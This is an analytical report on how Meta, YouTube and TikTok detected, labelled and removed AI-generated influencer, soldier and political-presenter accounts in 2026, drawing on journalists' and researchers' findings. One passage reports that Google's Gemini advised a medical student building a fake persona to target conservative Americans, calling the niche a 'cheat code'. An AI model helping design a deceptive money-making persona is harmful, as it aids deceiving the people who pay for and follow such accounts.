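OnlyFans requires a verified human behind each account, and it told Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates digital deception, that this account had one. Silverman subscribed and found pictures that seemed to show a real woman who hid her face, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) in *Briefing*, a newsletter from the publication Indicator. The feet in the pictures may have been real, although the face that made the account famous was AI-generated. OnlyFans later told the Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rules, which require creators to be verified adults. The two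 statements seem to conflict, unless the company checked again and reached a different conclusion. The operator moved to Fanvue, which allows AI models, and the new account received more than 10,000 likes within days.

### From exposure to removal

Fast Company reported on March 11 that Foster was AI-generated, and The Daily Beast did the same a day later. By March 13, Silverman had sent Meta a list of ten AI influencers on Instagram, including Foster, who posted fake pictures with celebrities and did not disclose that they were synthetic. Together they had nearly three million followers. A Meta spokesperson said the company would review the accounts, but nine were still online when Silverman and Mantzarlis published their newsletter.

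The Post then asked Foster's operator for comment. The operator didn't reply, but the following Wednesday the account posted a new picture of her aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. That Wednesday was almost certainly March 18, because the Post's article mentions the removal of the OnlyFans account, which Silverman had been able to visit only days earlier. By March 21, Particle News' *Viral Instagram MAGA Army star revealed as AI-generated persona* had reported that the Instagram account was removed.

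Foster's account therefore lasted between seven and ten days after the Fast Company article, and at least five days after Meta had agreed to review it. That is slow for an account that journalists had already exposed. But Foster had gained her million followers before the article, so even a removal on March 11 would have done little to limit her growth. Instagram's bigger failure was letting an unlabelled account grow that fast for 15 weeks.

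The Indian broadcaster NDTV also reported that other accounts soon appeared with the same pictures. The original operator may have wanted the audience back, or strangers may have saved the pictures and hoped to attract their own followers. Copies should be easier to detect than the original was, because a platform can compare new uploads with pictures from an account it has removed. It is unclear how many copies there were or how long they lasted.

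### A removal without a named rule

Meta did not respond to the Post before publication. Shortly afterwards, the company confirmed that Instagram had removed the account for violating its policies, according to *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, an article from the Cypriot news outlet Politis. The Italian newspaper La Sicilia gives the same reason, but neither outlet names the policy.

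Meta required users to declare photorealistic AI-generated video, but Foster's first post was a video without a declaration. Diaz thought that Meta left unpaid posts like Foster's to outside fact-checkers, who had failed to filter them. That explanation was out of date for the United States, where Meta had ended its fact-checking programme.

In a similar case, Meta did say which rule it had applied. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* describes 23 Instagram accounts, with more than two million followers in total, that showed AI-generated women wearing a betting site's logo. Instagram removed 21 of them. A spokesperson cited Meta's rules on branded content and its Authentic Identity Representation policy, which prohibits "identity misrepresentation to mislead or deceive others".

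The identity policy fills a gap in Meta's other rules because it can apply to a single invented soldier or nurse whose account somebody runs by hand. It also covers still images. Meta would only have to prove that the account holder was deceiving people about who they were, not that AI made a picture. The Army had no record of Foster, which would have been useful initial evidence.

But Meta doesn't seem to have applied the policy to every such account. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* covered an earlier group of half a dozen synthetic women with about a million followers. One account's pictures of its character in a gym with the wrestler John Cena got over 3.2 million likes. After Silverman contacted Meta about the group, Meta removed the accounts that had posted celebrity pictures but left up many other AI influencer accounts that had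 not labelled their posts or profiles.

This suggests that Meta removed the accounts more for fake pictures of famous people than for missing labels. Foster's pictures showed her with Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, so her account would have qualified for removal on that ground too. Indicator now counts 14 such influencer accounts on Instagram, Threads and Facebook that Meta removed after Indicator's reporting. Foster's was probably one of them, because she was on Silverman's list, but Indicator doesn't name her in the tally.

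Meta's critics already knew about the technique. In January, 404 Media's *Instagram AI influencers are defaming celebrities with sex scandals* had described AI-made women who posted fake pictures of themselves in bed with celebrities such as LeBron James and sent viewers to an adult site. It noted that the posts broke two Instagram policies, because the celebrities had not consented and the account holders had not disclosed using AI. Foster's account was still online two months later.

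### Emily Hart's two accounts

Sam, the medical student behind Emily Hart, told KQED that he had come across an AI-made "blonde military girl that uploads pictures with Donald Trump" and wanted to create something similar. He could see that she had a huge audience despite being artificial. He did not name her, but the description fits Foster, who had been posting for more than a month when he started in January. Other AI-made soldiers were also popular, so he may have meant a different one.

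Sam first tried an Indian version, but the Indian women Gemini generated looked fake to him, and he decided that Indian men would spend less than Americans. Gemini then suggested conservative Americans as a market and called the niche a "cheat code", according to a transcript he gave to WIRED. Google replied that its chatbot had answered a question about how to reach an audience with particular beliefs.

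Emily had more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month, according to the summary of WIRED's April 21 report in ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026). In February Instagram banned the account, which can't have been more than two months old, for "fraudulent" activity. IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* says Sam's posts ran unlabelled "for months", which could be true of Facebook but hardly of Instagram.

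Instagram deserves some credit for banning Emily's avatar account, which was of modest size, before the press had exposed it. The ban came about two months before WIRED's article. Instagram's own systems may have caught the account, or enough users may have complained. "Fraudulent" could refer to the false identity, to selling pictures of a woman who did not exist, or to the tricks Sam used to inflate his views. Sam says he wasn't scamming anyone.

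Emily's Facebook account was still active when WIRED published its report, but it appeared to be gone less than two days later, when The Independent published *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer says ‘super dumb’* (2026). NDTV also places the removal after WIRED's report. The Facebook account therefore stayed up at least seven weeks longer than the Instagram one, and as many as eleven if the Instagram ban came at the start of February.

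Emily's Facebook profile had the same name and face as her Instagram account, but it should have looked more suspicious because Sam accidentally set its location to New Delhi. A man who wrote to her noticed and asked whether she had been to India. He then warned her that the country was unsafe for women, without suspecting that he might be talking to an Indian man. The invented name also broke Facebook's rule that people use their everyday names.

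The simplest explanation is that Instagram acted against one account for its activity and nobody at Meta looked for the operator's other accounts. A quieter profile on Facebook would not have triggered an automated system that responded to complaints or unusual activity on Instagram. Sam may also have registered the two accounts with different details, making the link harder to find, though a search for the name would have been enough.

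It is also possible that Meta looked at the Facebook account and found nothing fraudulent. If so, it is odd that the account disappeared so soon after WIRED's article, unless Sam deleted it himself. Meta has not explained the difference. It can act across its services, since the 14 removals that Indicator counts included accounts on three of them, but journalists had found those accounts.

A ban on one service was therefore only a partial loss for an operator. Sam lost his main source of new customers, but he could still post as Emily elsewhere, and Meta's decision did not affect her Fanvue page.

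### How far to trust Sam's figures

Nearly everything known about Emily's success comes from Sam. He told KQED that the account reached 20 million views, and he told WIRED that single clips had three, five or ten million. He also says he earned a few thousand dollars a month from Fanvue subscriptions and T-shirts with slogans such as "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats". Outsiders can't check the views because the Instagram account is gone, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

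The income is plausible. Sam says subscribers tipped him $10 or $20 at a time, so to make $3,000 from tips alone he would have needed 150 to 300 tips, or one for every 50 to 100 of his 15,000 followers. The views are harder to judge. Sam said his trick with the hidden swimsuit picture brought in 10,000 to 50,000 views per clip, but elsewhere he claimed millions. Two or three very popular clips would explain the gap.

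ThePrint quotes a sceptic on X who objected that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. The original Instagram account had been offline for about two months by then, so the sceptic was probably looking at the Facebook account or a copy.

Sam's best-known claim is that he also tried a liberal version of Emily, which flopped. He told WIRED, in comments ThePrint also reports, that this was because Democrats recognise AI slop and ignore it, while Trump's supporters are "super dumb". EJ Dickson, who wrote the WIRED report, told KQED that the liberal character had dyed red hair and a nose ring and posted selfies with a coffee cup in Bushwick, Brooklyn. Dickson thought the character was generic and less developed than Emily.

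Sam's comparison was a poor experiment because he had refined Emily every day and put less work into the other character. Even Emily had needed three weeks to reach her first 1,000 followers. His experience is weak evidence on whether Democrats are better at spotting AI, but it is more useful as evidence about operators. Sam disliked Trump, tried both sides and stayed with the one that made money, and other spammers may have done the same.

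### What AFP found in May

Instagram still had similar accounts after Foster's and Hart's were removed. In May, AFP described an Instagram clip, set to the Village People's "YMCA", in which an avatar playing a "MAGA patriot" says she "came out of the closet as a Trump supporter". The Star reported that the avatar with the $500 artwork was also on Instagram. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who thinks many such accounts use politics to make money, expected more of them as the election approached.

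Foster and Hart fit Schiff's view well, since both led followers to a page where they could pay. But a payment link also makes an account's purpose easy to see. Someone who wanted to influence voters and had nothing to sell would leave no such clue, so the accounts journalists can explain will tend to be commercial. Hart's case is unusual because her creator came forward, which the person behind Foster has never done.

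An account started to make money could later be used for politics. Joan Donovan, the Boston University researcher, warned that anonymous operators could turn such accounts into a "bot army" for propaganda or wartime talking points. "We don't even know if selling feet pics is Jessica Foster's final form," she told the Post. There is no evidence that Foster's operator had any such plan. Still, a million followers would have had some value to a buyer with a political aim, so Meta has reason to remove a deceptive account even when it is fairly sure the owner only wants money.

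AFP also found AI accounts that attacked Trump, including the Facebook page that showed him on a tricycle. Its story doesn't mention how many followers the page had or whether the page's posts carried AI labels, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta treated pro-Trump and anti-Trump accounts alike. The version published in The Star includes no reply from Meta or any other platform.

### Meta's answer to the New York Times

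Meta made its fullest public comment on the political avatars in April, in the New York Times investigation that also covered the 304 accounts on TikTok. The company cited its disclosure rule for photorealistic posts and the penalties for breaking it. According to The Star's reprint, Meta also said that AI-generated content can be challenging to identify, especially as the technology evolves. The statement, as reported, did not mention any particular account.

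Foster's pictures were full of mistakes, which complicates the claim about difficulty. The name tape on her uniform read "JESSICA", where the Army puts a surname. Her insignia variously marked her as a staff sergeant, a graduate of Ranger School and a one-star general. She was shown speaking at the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Her Super Bowl picture featured the Kansas City Chiefs, who had not made the playoffs.

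Military veterans and users of Free Republic, a conservative forum, noticed the name tape, Diaz reported. People also called Foster out as AI in some of the more than 100,000 comments under her posts. Instagram therefore had warnings on its own site, although they were easy to miss among the heart-eyes emojis.

In Meta's defence, software that screens an enormous number of uploads doesn't normally check whether a uniform matches the wearer's rank, even though a person who knows uniforms can spot a wrong name tape in seconds. The pictures were convincing in the ways that matter to most viewers, such as showing the same face from post to post. Andrew Yoon of CivAI told AFP that such content was "increasingly difficult to detect, especially when made by sophisticated operators". Meta's explanation is reasonable for Foster's first video, which came from an unknown account with no followers.

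That explanation is much less convincing for the rest of the time the account was up. Few new accounts gain a million followers in under four months, so Meta could have a person review each one that does. By March 13, Meta also had a journalist's list that named Foster, so it no longer had to identify the account itself, but the account stayed up for at least five more days.

A test by Indicator in March raises doubts about whether Instagram was detecting even easy cases of AI-generated content. Alexios Mantzarlis, the publication's other founder, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or about 14 per cent. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 per cent of what he posted, while YouTube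 labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third.

These figures mostly measure whether the tool had put a signal in the file, whether the signal survived the upload and whether the platform acted on it, rather than how well a platform can recognise an AI picture by its appearance. Meta was partly responsible for the first step too, since it did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own generator. Instagram was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since Indicator's previous test in October. The test files came from well-known tools, and two of Instagram's competitors labelled most of them.

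Sam used one of those tools. Google had become more consistent about attaching Content Credentials, so some of Emily's pictures may have reached Instagram with a record of their origin. But Sam also used a custom AI tool to design her, and it isn't known what he did to the files before he posted them. If the records were intact, Instagram could have labelled the pictures without examining her eyes or hair for signs of AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, had told the company in March to do far more to detect and label high-risk AI content.

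Meta says only that it "may apply" penalties for leaving off a label, according to policy text quoted by The Independent. It is not known to have punished anyone for this in any of these cases. Hart was reportedly banned for fraud, the gambling accounts had misrepresented their identity, and Foster had broken a policy that Meta did not name. When the Times asked about political avatars, Meta cited its disclosure rule, but the removals it had explained were based on other rules.

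Meta may well prefer those rules because deception about identity is a more serious offence than a missing label and justifies taking down a whole account. But the disclosure rule alone then does little to deter operators. They risked losing followers at once if they declared the use of AI, and they faced no known penalty for omitting the label. An undeclared account could grow for months, as Foster's did.

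## YouTube and its channels of AI political presenters

Few of the accounts in the New York Times investigation were on YouTube. Eric Nelson, the Alethea analyst, found nine YouTube channels with AI-made political presenters, compared with the 304 TikTok accounts in the investigation. According to The Star's reprint, YouTube replied that it was reviewing the channels and terminating those that broke its policies on spam and deceptive practices.

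YouTube does not appear to have published how many of the nine channels it terminated. It didn't give the Times a number, and Alethea's short note about the investigation doesn't include the channels' names or what happened to them. Without the names, outsiders can't look up the channels.

YouTube promised less than TikTok, which said it was removing every account on the Times's list. Some of the nine channels may have passed YouTube's review and stayed up. TikTok also said it had found no covert influence operation, while YouTube's statement, as the Times reported it, included no finding about who ran the channels or why.

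Nelson provided no view counts or sample videos for the nine channels, so judging which rules apply to them requires an assumption about how they worked. The most natural assumption is that they resembled the TikTok accounts, with short, repetitive clips of an invented person praising Trump and asking viewers to follow.

### Termination for spam

YouTube can put an AI label on such a channel's videos, cut off its advertising income or terminate it. In its reply to the Times, YouTube mentioned only termination.

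The closest published text from that spring, a May 1, 2026 copy of YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*, did not mention AI. Its examples of banned material included "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience", the same content posted repeatedly across channels, and videos meant to get viewers to subscribe. A group of AI avatars sharing one script could break all of these rules.

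YouTube's general definition of video spam was narrower than its examples. Under the definition, repetitive posting counted as spam only if it also lured viewers to another site with a false promise, drew clicks with talk of fast money or sent people to harmful sites. An avatar channel that sold nothing and only asked Trump supporters to subscribe would fit the examples but not the definition. YouTube also told creators they could ask for subscriptions.

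By July 28, YouTube had replaced that page with a shorter one, its *Spam Policy*, which does mention AI. A new clause on "automated or synthetic mass-production" bans using AI or other automation to produce large numbers of near-identical videos. The example is a set of channels that use the same music and repetitive AI images, with an AI-written script read aloud in each video. The policy now also explicitly covers coordinated networks of channels.

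The new clause would have suited the nine channels if somebody was mass-producing them. It would do little about a single presenter whose operator posts one or two carefully made clips a day, because the test is volume and sameness. YouTube was already terminating political avatar channels under the old wording, so the new wording probably made terminations easier to explain but didn't make many more channels eligible for termination.

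Under both versions, YouTube may terminate a channel outright, or it may remove a video and issue a warning, after which three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. YouTube doesn't specify which violations lead straight to termination.

YouTube also appears to have software that evaluates groups of channels together. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a paper by Google researchers on a system that terminated 50,000 clusters, containing 130,000 channels, over six months. The clusters averaged 2.6 channels, so the system can evidently act on very small groups. It could have caught the nine channels if they were linked to one another or to other channels, but Nelson's published remarks don't establish whether they were.

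### Loss of advertising income

YouTube shares advertising revenue only with channels it admits to the Partner Program. Reviewers look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions, so the review is a form of account-level enforcement.

In July 2026, YouTube divided its rule against "inauthentic content" into three categories, two of which are relevant to political avatars. "Generic or repetitive content" covers channels whose videos appear to come from a template. "AI personas related to sensitive topics" covers AI-generated people who deliver information on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics.

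TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) dates the change to July 16, but a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the company had only reworded its guidance and that its rules on what can earn money "have not changed". Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, made the same point to Search Engine Journal, which noted that the old label had given creators little idea of what put their earnings at risk.

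If YouTube is right, some political AI presenters were already ineligible for advertising money in April, under a rule their operators would have struggled to discover. But that rule probably didn't cover the nine channels. YouTube says the category includes content that "presents itself as a human expert providing advice to viewers", and its examples are an AI doctor, AI podcast hosts with investment tips and AI personas who interpret the law. A woman at a racetrack who tells Trump supporters that they have just made a friend doesn't pose as an expert or give advice, so the rule on templates is a better fit.

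The penalty only hurts channels that depend on advertising income. Sam made his money from Emily Hart on Fanvue, and someone who wanted to influence voters might not need income at all. Search Engine Journal reported that the videos can also stay on YouTube if they don't break its other rules.

### Labels that YouTube applies itself

YouTube's disclosure rule applies to realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered. *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the October 2026 version, adds music to the older list of real people, real places and realistic scenes. It still includes no example of an invented person talking to the camera.

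The larger change came on May 27, when YouTube announced that it would automatically label a video if its systems detect significant photorealistic AI content and the creator hasn't stated whether they used AI (Quartz, 2026). In principle, YouTube no longer has to rely on creators' honesty.

The operator can often remove the label. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says creators can change the disclosure themselves if they think the system made a mistake. The exceptions are videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and videos with Content Credentials that mark them as fully AI-generated. YouTube later added an exception for labels its staff apply after a manual review. But an operator who uses another company's generator and removes the file's Content Credentials can answer "No". Lying carries a modest risk, since creators who "consistently" fail to disclose may face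 a manual label, removal of videos or suspension from the Partner Program.

YouTube also moved the label to a more visible place, directly below the player for long videos and over the picture for Shorts, its short vertical clips. This changed less for political videos, because in 2024 YouTube was already putting a more prominent label on the player for sensitive topics such as elections.

YouTube's automatic system would probably have labelled videos on some of the nine channels, at least until their operators objected. In Indicator's March test, before the new system, YouTube labelled roughly half of the AI files. A label would have informed viewers but done little else, since YouTube says a label alone doesn't affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

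### Graphika's AI pundits

*Pundit by Prompt*, a summer report by Sadek and Turner (2026) for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes more than 300 accounts, channels and other assets on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. All of them posted or promoted AI-made commentators on world affairs. The report gives some idea of how labels affect this kind of channel.

The first part of the collection is more than 150 assets that the analysts identified in May and June. These assets used a recurring cast of invented experts who discussed geopolitics, technology, investment and gold and silver prices in English, French, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish. One of these characters appeared on 154 channels, often enough that social media users turned it into a meme. The second part is more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of real people, including the television presenter Rachel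 Maddow and the retired colonel Douglas Macgregor.

The AI presenters were not Trump supporters. Much of their commentary was factual and unbiased, but anti-Western and pro-Chinese views kept recurring. That could suggest a propaganda operation, so Sadek and Turner looked for one. They could not identify the operators or confirm that the assets belonged to one network, although they thought a shared system for generating and promoting the videos was likely. They also considered money a possible motive. An expert on silver prices reappears on 154 channels, which looks more like a business than a government campaign. But a business would have little reason to promote these political views unless they drew viewers.

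Most of the videos on YouTube carried an AI label, but Sadek and Turner saw none on this content on the other platforms. YouTube's automatic labelling system started during the same weeks, so the labels could have come from the operators or from YouTube. Viewers still subscribed, and some left comments and questions for the invented experts. This observation has no unlabelled group for comparison, but it suggests that a label doesn't stop an AI pundit from finding an audience.

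YouTube also removed many of these channels, and more than 200 were gone by the time Graphika published the report on July 21. Since the collection included only a little over 300 accounts across all platforms, roughly two-thirds or more of its YouTube channels must have been gone. The reasons Sadek and Turner could find included violations of Google's or YouTube's terms of service and of the Community Guidelines. These categories are too broad to separate spam from the impersonation of real people, but they do mean that honest labelling did not protect channels from removal.

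### Invented collapse in Democratic-run states

YouTube does not appear to have written a new election rule for the midterms. An April 15 copy of its policy change log lists no 2026 changes on elections or spam. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) set out Google's plans on September 9, citing the disclosure rule, the new automatic labels and the existing ban on misleading people about how, when and where to vote. None of these measures concerns an invented voter who expresses real opinions, or a false story about a bank.

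The "news" channels that Tani investigated for Semafor in August specialised in false stories about banks and shops. @MeganWright62, the channel behind the Walmart rumour that Trump shared, also posted AI-generated videos about California grocery stores running out of food and teachers quitting en masse. Other channels announced the closure of Ford and General Motors plants in California, although neither company has had a factory there for decades.

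The only large count comes from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, which told Tani that it had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed. They used YouTube's likeness protection programme, which searches for videos that show a participant's face and lets that person request their removal. Many of the accounts carried AI-generated content with false or misleading claims about Newsom and California. Because the search started from Newsom's face, the count could include ordinary deepfakes as well as fake news channels, and it doesn't show how many channels had an AI presenter.

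Likeness protection works against these channels because they keep depicting Newsom. It would not have worked against the nine channels if they had shown only invented people, because a real person has to enrol in the programme.

New York Reports began with an AI avatar who described an economic collapse supposedly caused by the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and later switched to what sounded like a human narrator over AI-enhanced stock images. Tani reports nearly 300,000 views for the channel's video about Wells Fargo leaving California for Florida, a story the operator had assembled from unrelated reports about a branch closure in Iowa and a new office in Florida. He gives 200,000 for a video about JP Morgan leaving New York and 90,000 for one about Target closing all its stores in the city. Together the three had almost 600,000 views, more than the known count for any single TikTok avatar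 post that the Times reported, though view counts on different platforms aren't strictly comparable.

After Semafor flagged New York Reports, Pump Scope, Tax Exodus and similar channels to YouTube on a Friday, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed them for spam, citing high volumes of repetitive content rather than the accuracy of their stories. YouTube did not cite its ban on titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't contain, though that rule was more closely related to the deception. In January 2025 it had announced stricter enforcement of the ban for news and politics, which would start in India and expand to other countries.

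Nine channels with AI-generated pro-Trump presenters were a small part of YouTube's problem with artificial presenters. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) found that YouTube suspended most of a group of similar channels during the investigation, after they had reached millions of people. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a network with a far larger audience, which used synthetic news anchors to cover the war in Ukraine.

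### Actors in place of avatars

Tani's August article caught the attention of Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham, founders of Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content. They had noticed around a dozen channels that used the same kind of script but had real people on camera. For *Paid actors, AI writing* (2026), Tani worked with them to trace the network to Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate whose companies hired people to read political scripts. One casting notice offered $26 per video.

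The evidence linking the channels is much stronger than anything published about the nine. Seven of the channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and ten shared a piece of music. An actor told Semafor that the broker who paid him was Casgains, one of Chan's companies. A Casgains web page tracked several of the channels under the heading "anti-Dem".

Riddance believed that the network used actors to escape YouTube's AI labels. That would make sense under YouTube's rules, which exempt AI-written scripts, titles and thumbnails from disclosure, so a video of an actor reading a chatbot's text needs no disclosure. The advertising rule on AI personas doesn't apply to human actors either. An actor costs $26 a video, far more than the $1 to $3 that Zuhair Lakhani of Doublespeed estimated for an avatar post, although the actors' videos were probably longer. If Riddance is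 right about the motive, at least one operator thought avoiding labels was worth the extra money, whatever YouTube says about their effect on recommendations.

The network had over 45 million views and 90,000 comments. According to the tracking page for one channel, Victoria Foster, 85 per cent of its audience was American, 80 per cent was male and 80 per cent was over 55. These figures come from the company's own dashboard, but they are better evidence of an American audience than any published for the TikTok avatars.

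Semafor published the investigation on September 2. By the following evening, YouTube had terminated 20 channels for spam: the 13 in the investigation and seven related ones, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). YouTube never gave such a clear figure for Nelson's nine. The removal of the seven related channels shows that YouTube could search beyond a reporter's list, at least once someone else had traced the initial channels.

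The motive is harder to establish than the network. Tani concluded that Chan wanted advertising money and had noticed that attacks on Democrats drew viewers. One bearded host, "Felmon", first appeared on a channel that attacked Trump. That channel went quiet in May as its videos lost momentum, and a few weeks later he was attacking Democrats on New York Reports. Chan denied any connection with New York Reports, and the host may have been an actor hired by two separate clients. Chan also denied working for campaigns or using AI-generated anchors. After YouTube terminated the channels, he presented himself as acting from conviction and said his studio had exposed "hypocritical socialists". He could have believed that and also wanted the advertising money, and YouTube didn't have to determine his motive to call the channels spam.

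Chan's own posts suggest that a well-organised operator can recover from channel terminations. He wrote on X that he had lost 95 per cent of his channels in January, and in April he claimed to have more than 106 running and to be aiming for 300 by May. However, Chan had a service to sell, and The Next Web notes that nobody has audited his figures.

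## Fake soldier accounts reported to all three companies

The cases so far are hard to compare across the three companies because different people found different accounts on each service and asked about them at different times. The fact-checking site PolitiFact came closer to a like-for-like comparison in April 2026, when it found similar AI avatar accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube and asked all three companies about them in the same period.

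These accounts showed invented US service members, many of them crying or in dire conditions, during the war with Iran that began on February 28. They were not campaigning for Trump, and none of the scripts PolitiFact quoted mentioned a candidate or an election. One script did borrow his slogan, with a soldier surrounded by snow saying she was standing her ground "to help make America great again", then asking whether she had earned a follow yet. The accounts are a useful comparison because their operators used much the same methods as those behind the pro-Trump avatars, repeating scripts and constantly asking for follows.

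### Eleven accounts and 29.6 million views

*Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) identified at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-generated service members. The article's source list names seven Facebook pages, three TikTok accounts and one YouTube channel. Together the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. An earlier version of the article gave 24.9 million views for the same number of accounts and followers, so the view count is probably approximate.

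That is about 170 views per follower, which suggests most views came from people who did not follow the accounts. Average views also varied widely by account, from 628 to 466,192. If those are averages per video, about 64 videos at the top rate would account for all 29.6 million views, so one or two accounts may have drawn most of them.

Accounts often stuck to one type of background and script. The women tended to speak to their parents and the men to their partners, often while holding a photograph. In a TikTok video with more than 764,000 views, a man wept for a dead comrade in front of a flag-draped coffin. In a video from April 12, a soldier told her father that it was almost Christmas and asked for a tap on "the little red plus" on her profile. The red plus is TikTok's follow button, but the clip appears to come from the YouTube channel Duty First, so whoever posted it probably made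 it for TikTok or copied it from there.

Some of the videos carried AI labels, and some still showed the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. Commenters seemed to believe the soldiers were real, even under labelled videos. Tuquero does not say how many videos had labels or whether people reacted differently to those without them. It would take an experiment to find out whether labels change what viewers believe.

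### Three removals and three explanations

All the accounts PolitiFact had asked about were offline by April 15. Tuquero's source list gives the same date for the email exchanges with the three companies and for PolitiFact's last visits to the accounts. The removals were therefore probably quick, although the article doesn't say when PolitiFact first contacted the companies.

| Company | Accounts on PolitiFact's list | What the company did by April 15 | Ground it gave |
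|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Three accounts | TikTok removed the accounts. | TikTok prohibits AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, such as an active conflict. |
| Meta | Seven Facebook pages | Facebook removed the pages. | The pages violated Facebook's policies. The reply, as reported, named no policy but added that the pages were not monetised. |
| YouTube | One channel | YouTube removed the channel. | The channel violated YouTube's spam policies. |

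YouTube gave much the same reason it gave the New York Times for terminating political avatar channels. Meta left the policy unnamed, as it had with Jessica Foster.

Facebook's remark about money presumably meant that it was not paying the operators through its creator programmes, which reward popular videos. The operators could still have been earning money elsewhere. A Facebook page called Brave Marine, with 31,000 followers, linked to a website that listed jobs at a maritime company. The telephone number in that website's registration had appeared in earlier fraud campaigns. In one video, a soldier cried about home and then promoted a "shop link" that the account's profile did not contain.

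Daniel Schiff of Purdue told PolitiFact that operators may add links to clothing or intimate content once an account has enough followers. A page that earned nothing in April might therefore have been building an audience to sell to later.

*AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* (2026), a Military.com article, quotes Eugene Volokh, an emeritus law professor at UCLA, on the legal position. Volokh said the US Constitution generally protects someone who falsely claims to be a soldier just to gain fame or influence. He said someone who uses the lie to get money could face lawsuits or even prosecution, whether or not the soldier is AI-generated. The Pentagon referred Military.com's questions to the FBI, which had not replied when the article came out.

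The companies could remove the accounts without settling any of this, because their own rules go further than the law. Meta's reply would have been more useful if it had named the rule. Military.com also sent questions to Meta and got no answer. In an article published eight days after PolitiFact's, Military.com complained that Meta had not explained how it enforces its disclosure rules at scale or how quickly it identifies deceptive accounts.

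### TikTok's two explanations in one week

TikTok told PolitiFact that the soldier accounts had posted misleading content. A day after PolitiFact's article, the Times published TikTok's finding that spammers were behind the 304 political avatar accounts.

Part of the difference is in the content. A video of a weeping soldier at the front gives a false picture of a real war, while an avatar who says she loves Trump isn't describing an event. TikTok's rules prohibit misleading AI content about "a crisis event, like a natural disaster or conflict", even if it is labeled.

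Citing a content rule has the advantage that anyone can watch the video and judge whether the rule fits, whereas outsiders can't check a finding about spammers that way. The rule also applies whatever the operator wanted, so TikTok did not have to work out the motive.

It also comes closer to the harm to military families, which a finding of spam does not address. Thirteen US service members had died in the war by April 15. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, told PolitiFact that the videos heighten anxiety among families already living with a lot of uncertainty. She also worried about trust, because military branches and support organisations use the same social media services to give families verified information.

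An operator can avoid the content rule fairly easily. If the same soldier stands in front of a plain wall and asks for followers without mentioning a war, TikTok has a much weaker case that she misleads anyone about a conflict. The spam rules would still apply if the operator had posted the same clip on a dozen accounts.

TikTok had used both kinds of rule at once the month before, when it removed 52 accounts that showed AI-generated women as Iranian soldiers. It cited its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content. NDTV reported that TikTok also said the accounts did not appear to belong to a covert influence operation. TikTok could presumably have given a similar combination of reasons in April, since the soldier accounts begged for follows and the political avatars had no labels. It may have just answered the question each newsroom asked, since PolitiFact was checking whether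 videos were real and the Times was looking into political manipulation.

### Spam or wartime propaganda

PolitiFact and Schiff both leaned towards the view that the fake soldier accounts were run to make money. Two companies that sell tools for detecting influence campaigns studied similar videos and saw them as propaganda.

Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes 47 inauthentic accounts that posted scenes of American soldiers in distress, military funerals and grieving children, and got over 40 million views. Cyabra considered them part of a pro-Iran campaign to make the United States look like it was failing. One account published seven videos within a minute. Another had built a following with harmless clips of children, switched to the war when it began, and got 17 million views. Cyabra called this account a sleeper, but a spammer who posts about whatever is popular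 would behave the same way.

The other study, dotNex's *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026), estimates that 110 TikTok accounts belonged to a coordinated campaign, probably foreign and linked to China. The best evidence of coordination is that several accounts posing as American soldiers mistakenly posted the same Indonesian text about an eruption of Mount Semeru, followed by US Army hashtags. This would be hard to explain without shared software or a shared supplier. The evidence of a connection to China is more mixed. It includes profile previews in Chinese, which may only reflect the language settings of whoever loaded the page, and a link from one profile to a Chinese service for making AI characters.

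None of this establishes a political motive. About 30 per cent of the accounts with female soldiers later sold products in English and Spanish, and dotNex acknowledged that parts of the campaign might use accounts for hire. The campaign's 52,138 posts drew only 3.9 million views, or about 74 each, while PolitiFact's 11 accounts drew more than seven times as many in total.

Cyabra thought the videos of crying soldiers were meant to suggest an American defeat, while dotNex thought they were meant to normalise the war and suppress opposition to it. If the same sort of clip can support opposite theories, its content is poor evidence of who made it. Neither company's published findings establish who ran the accounts PolitiFact found.

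There was a similar disagreement about the Iranian women. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes TikTok accounts, mostly created around February, whose AI-generated fighter pilots drew over 25 million views within days. Alethea called this an apparent information operation but could not definitively say who was responsible. TikTok had taken a different view of the 52 accounts it removed.

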